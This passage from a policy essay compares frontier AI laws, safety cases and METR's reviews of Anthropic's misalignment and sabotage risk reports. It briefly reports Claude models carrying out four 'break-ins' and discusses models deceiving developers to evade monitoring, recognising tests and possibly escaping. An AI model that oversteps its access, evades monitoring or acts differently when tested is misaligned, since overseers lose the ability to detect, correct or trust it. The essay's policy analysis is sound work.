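The fourth step goes further than most online safety duties because it can rule out a release. But the developer sets the threshold for ruling one out, subject to the Commission's supervision.

The American laws concentrate on disclosure. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators moved from liability towards transparency after the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. New York's legislature first voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped the ban when it amended the RAISE Act. Other states may follow California and New York, if they haven't already. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counted three state laws on frontier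 developers by June 2026.

In both states, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the harm must come from a single incident. If a model helped 1,000 unconnected fraudsters steal $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold.

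The Forum also notes that a reportable "critical safety incident" generally has to involve actual harm, such as a death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. Claude's four break-ins injured nobody and Anthropic found no concealment, so California probably could not have required a report on them. This is a serious weakness because there is so little evidence about near misses in this field.

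### Companies that write their own rules

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes published safety frameworks as the closest thing to an international consensus on frontier models. SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has made this criticism of Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his complaints, including that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding commitments on how it uses models internally. Calvin also objects that Anthropic's main safety policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot show that the risks are under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,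 replied that the company needs the flexibility, and pointed to its support for SB 53 when such laws were unpopular.

Amodei has a point, because a company that could be fined for every outdated detail would be foolish to put detailed plans in a binding document. But a regulator can only enforce what the document contains. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed this, and much of the argument was about the wording of OpenAI's own framework.

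Neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a developer under these rules by early December 2026. California's maximum fine of $1 million is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company has to make this argument, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the system is dangerous. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

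A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that people can check. An argument explains why the evidence supports each smaller claim. For example, a developer's main claim might be that offering its new chatbot to the public will not significantly increase the chance of a biological attack.

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives beginners little useful help | Beginners who use it do no better than those with only a search engine | A trial in which 200 volunteers plan harmless laboratory work |
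| Filters stop most dangerous requests | The filters catch known tricks, and all traffic passes through them | Attempts by outside experts to get past the filters, and a record of every route into the model |
| Thieves are unlikely to obtain the weights | Few staff can reach the weights, and the company would notice a large transfer | A simulated break-in by hired hackers |

A critic can see what the conclusion depends on, which is harder with a long list of safeguards. In this example, the filters are close to essential if the first claim is false, but matter much less if it is true.

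The second row is where a real case went wrong. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had not been running on contractors' conversations for 11 months. The gap covered 133 million exchanges, and Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous members of the public to plan an attack, so the added danger may have been small. But testing the classifiers could not have revealed the gap, because the tests would show how well they worked, not where they were switched off.

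Safety cases can also make people complacent. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Frontier developers face a similar temptation to assume a new model is safe because earlier ones caused no disaster.

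### METR's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed documents of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own actions. In its August 2026 report, which ran to 186 pages, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

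Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its misalignment argument as eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support the third, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the current models' training, and Anthropic's alignment tests. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so the argument depends heavily on the earlier claims.

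In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

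These conclusions are compatible because METR agreed mainly on the ground that the models could not yet cause a catastrophe, not because it trusted their training or Anthropic's safeguards. A badly misaligned model might still pose little risk if it lacks the skill to do much harm.

Passing a safety test is stronger evidence that a model is safe if the test catches more of the bad models. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is seriously misaligned, and the model passes a test that a well-behaved model would always pass. If a misaligned model would pass 60% of the time, the suspicion should fall only to about 6%. If it would pass 5% of the time, the suspicion should fall to about 0.6%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make a pass less informative.

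That weakness could also affect several claims at once. If two independent checks each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if both fail because the model detects that it is being watched, both will miss it nearly 20% of the time. A developer that presents four lines of evidence should explain how they could all be wrong for the same reason.

In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but found that the company's February report did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public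 reports that the model had automated any key field.

A regulator should not treat either review as approval of the document. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, the same may not be true of the next model, perhaps only months later. By November, METR was also less comfortable about automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the models available in July to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

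METR's access also depended on Anthropic. The October review relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the more detailed study in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared much more but redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate, since publishing such details could worsen the race between developers. It is also a good reason to give regulators the evidence in confidence and a legal right to demand more.

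### Does "reasonably practicable" work when nobody knows the probability?

The "reasonably practicable" test compares the cost of a safeguard with the risk it removes. In an invented example, a safeguard costs $200 million and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion.

| Chance of disaster without the safeguard | Expected harm prevented | Cost compared with harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
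| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | 0.04 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | 4 times |
| 1 in 1 million | $0.5 million | 400 times |

The company clearly has to adopt the safeguard in the first row and clearly does not have to in the last, while a court could go either way on the middle row. Well-informed people might defend any of the three probabilities for a new frontier model, so the result of the test would depend mostly on whose guess the court accepted.

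The test still works well for cheap precautions that are worth taking on almost any estimate, such as checking that the bioweapon filters cover every route into a model. If courts also made developers prove that a precaution costs too much, as in the *Edwards* mining case, uncertainty would count against them rather than the public.

Britain's nuclear regulation suggests how the "reasonably practicable" test can work alongside stricter rules. A company needs a licence before it builds a reactor. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as generally intolerable, however much it would cost to reduce. Below that limit, the operator must still reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

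AI regulators cannot copy the numerical limit on accident risk used for nuclear plants. Nuclear engineers can estimate that risk partly from how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data for estimating the risk that an AI model will deceive its developer. A regulator could still set limits on things it can measure. For example, it might forbid a developer to publish a model's weights if beginners in a controlled trial did much better at planning a dangerous experiment with the model than without it.

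A fixed limit is clear in advance and harder for a company to argue away under commercial pressure. But a test score may be a poor proxy for danger. The limit might block a useful medical model that poses little threat, or allow a dangerous one because the test measured the wrong things. Prior approval is more flexible, since officials can weigh all the evidence, but it depends on them being competent, independent and fast enough.

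### The three American bills

Members of the US Congress made three major proposals on frontier AI in late 2026, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

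| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Before release | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | The developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards, though the government can block a dangerous model |
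| Distinctive feature | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | A full licensing system | The least prescriptive of the three |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It follows an outline that its sponsors released on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy. It would apply before a developer uses a model internally, which addresses the danger that most online safety duties miss. Its limits on capability growth could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Its liability rule could help the shop and the safety authority in the invented refund case, although neither was the agent's customer.

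Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills but see delay as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could appear in that time. The White House is moving faster on audits and has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

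The main practical objection to prior approval is that the regulator may be too weak to use it well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that analysed an earlier blueprint, warns that a check before release is only as good as the staff and tools of CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. An understaffed agency could delay harmless releases or approve dangerous ones without understanding them. The Institute suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier companies. Assessors paid by developers would also have the same conflict of interest as auditors under the Digital Services Act.

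Companies worry that auditors would expose their trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* discusses this objection in connection with an earlier draft. Strict confidentiality rules can reduce that risk, though government evaluators inside several competing companies would make attractive targets for spies. Licensing also gives officials power over a technology that many people use to speak, organise and do business. A government could misuse that power against a company it disliked, so any bill needs clear criteria and a quick way to challenge decisions in court.

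How well these duties cover catastrophic risks depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Under a licensing system, the developer must show that its model is safe enough. If the government must instead prove a model dangerous before blocking it, the model can be released when the evidence is unclear. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. For irreversible harms, it makes more sense to put the burden on the developer, at least for the few models more capable than any already in use.

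Congress has also changed direction on state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called June's draft Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Supporters of a single national standard, including the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act in July, wanted to avoid rules that differ from state to state (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). A single standard would save companies some duplicated paperwork, but while Congress debates, the state laws are the only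 binding American rules written specifically for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

### Australia's proposed regulator

Australia's digital duty of care has much the same gap as the UK's Act, because it regulates services and lists particular harms. In November 2025, the government announced an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise existing regulators, not to license releases. A proposed AI safety regulator could go further, but only if Parliament gave it authority over developers as well as the companies that offer their models to Australians.

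Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so Australia would struggle to inspect their training or internal use. It has more influence over whether they can sell to Australians. Before they do, it could require them to share the safety report they have already written for the EU's AI Office and the test results behind it. This would add little work for developers and spare a small regulator from repeating every test. It would not protect Australians from a model that escaped or was stolen before its developer tried to sell it anywhere.
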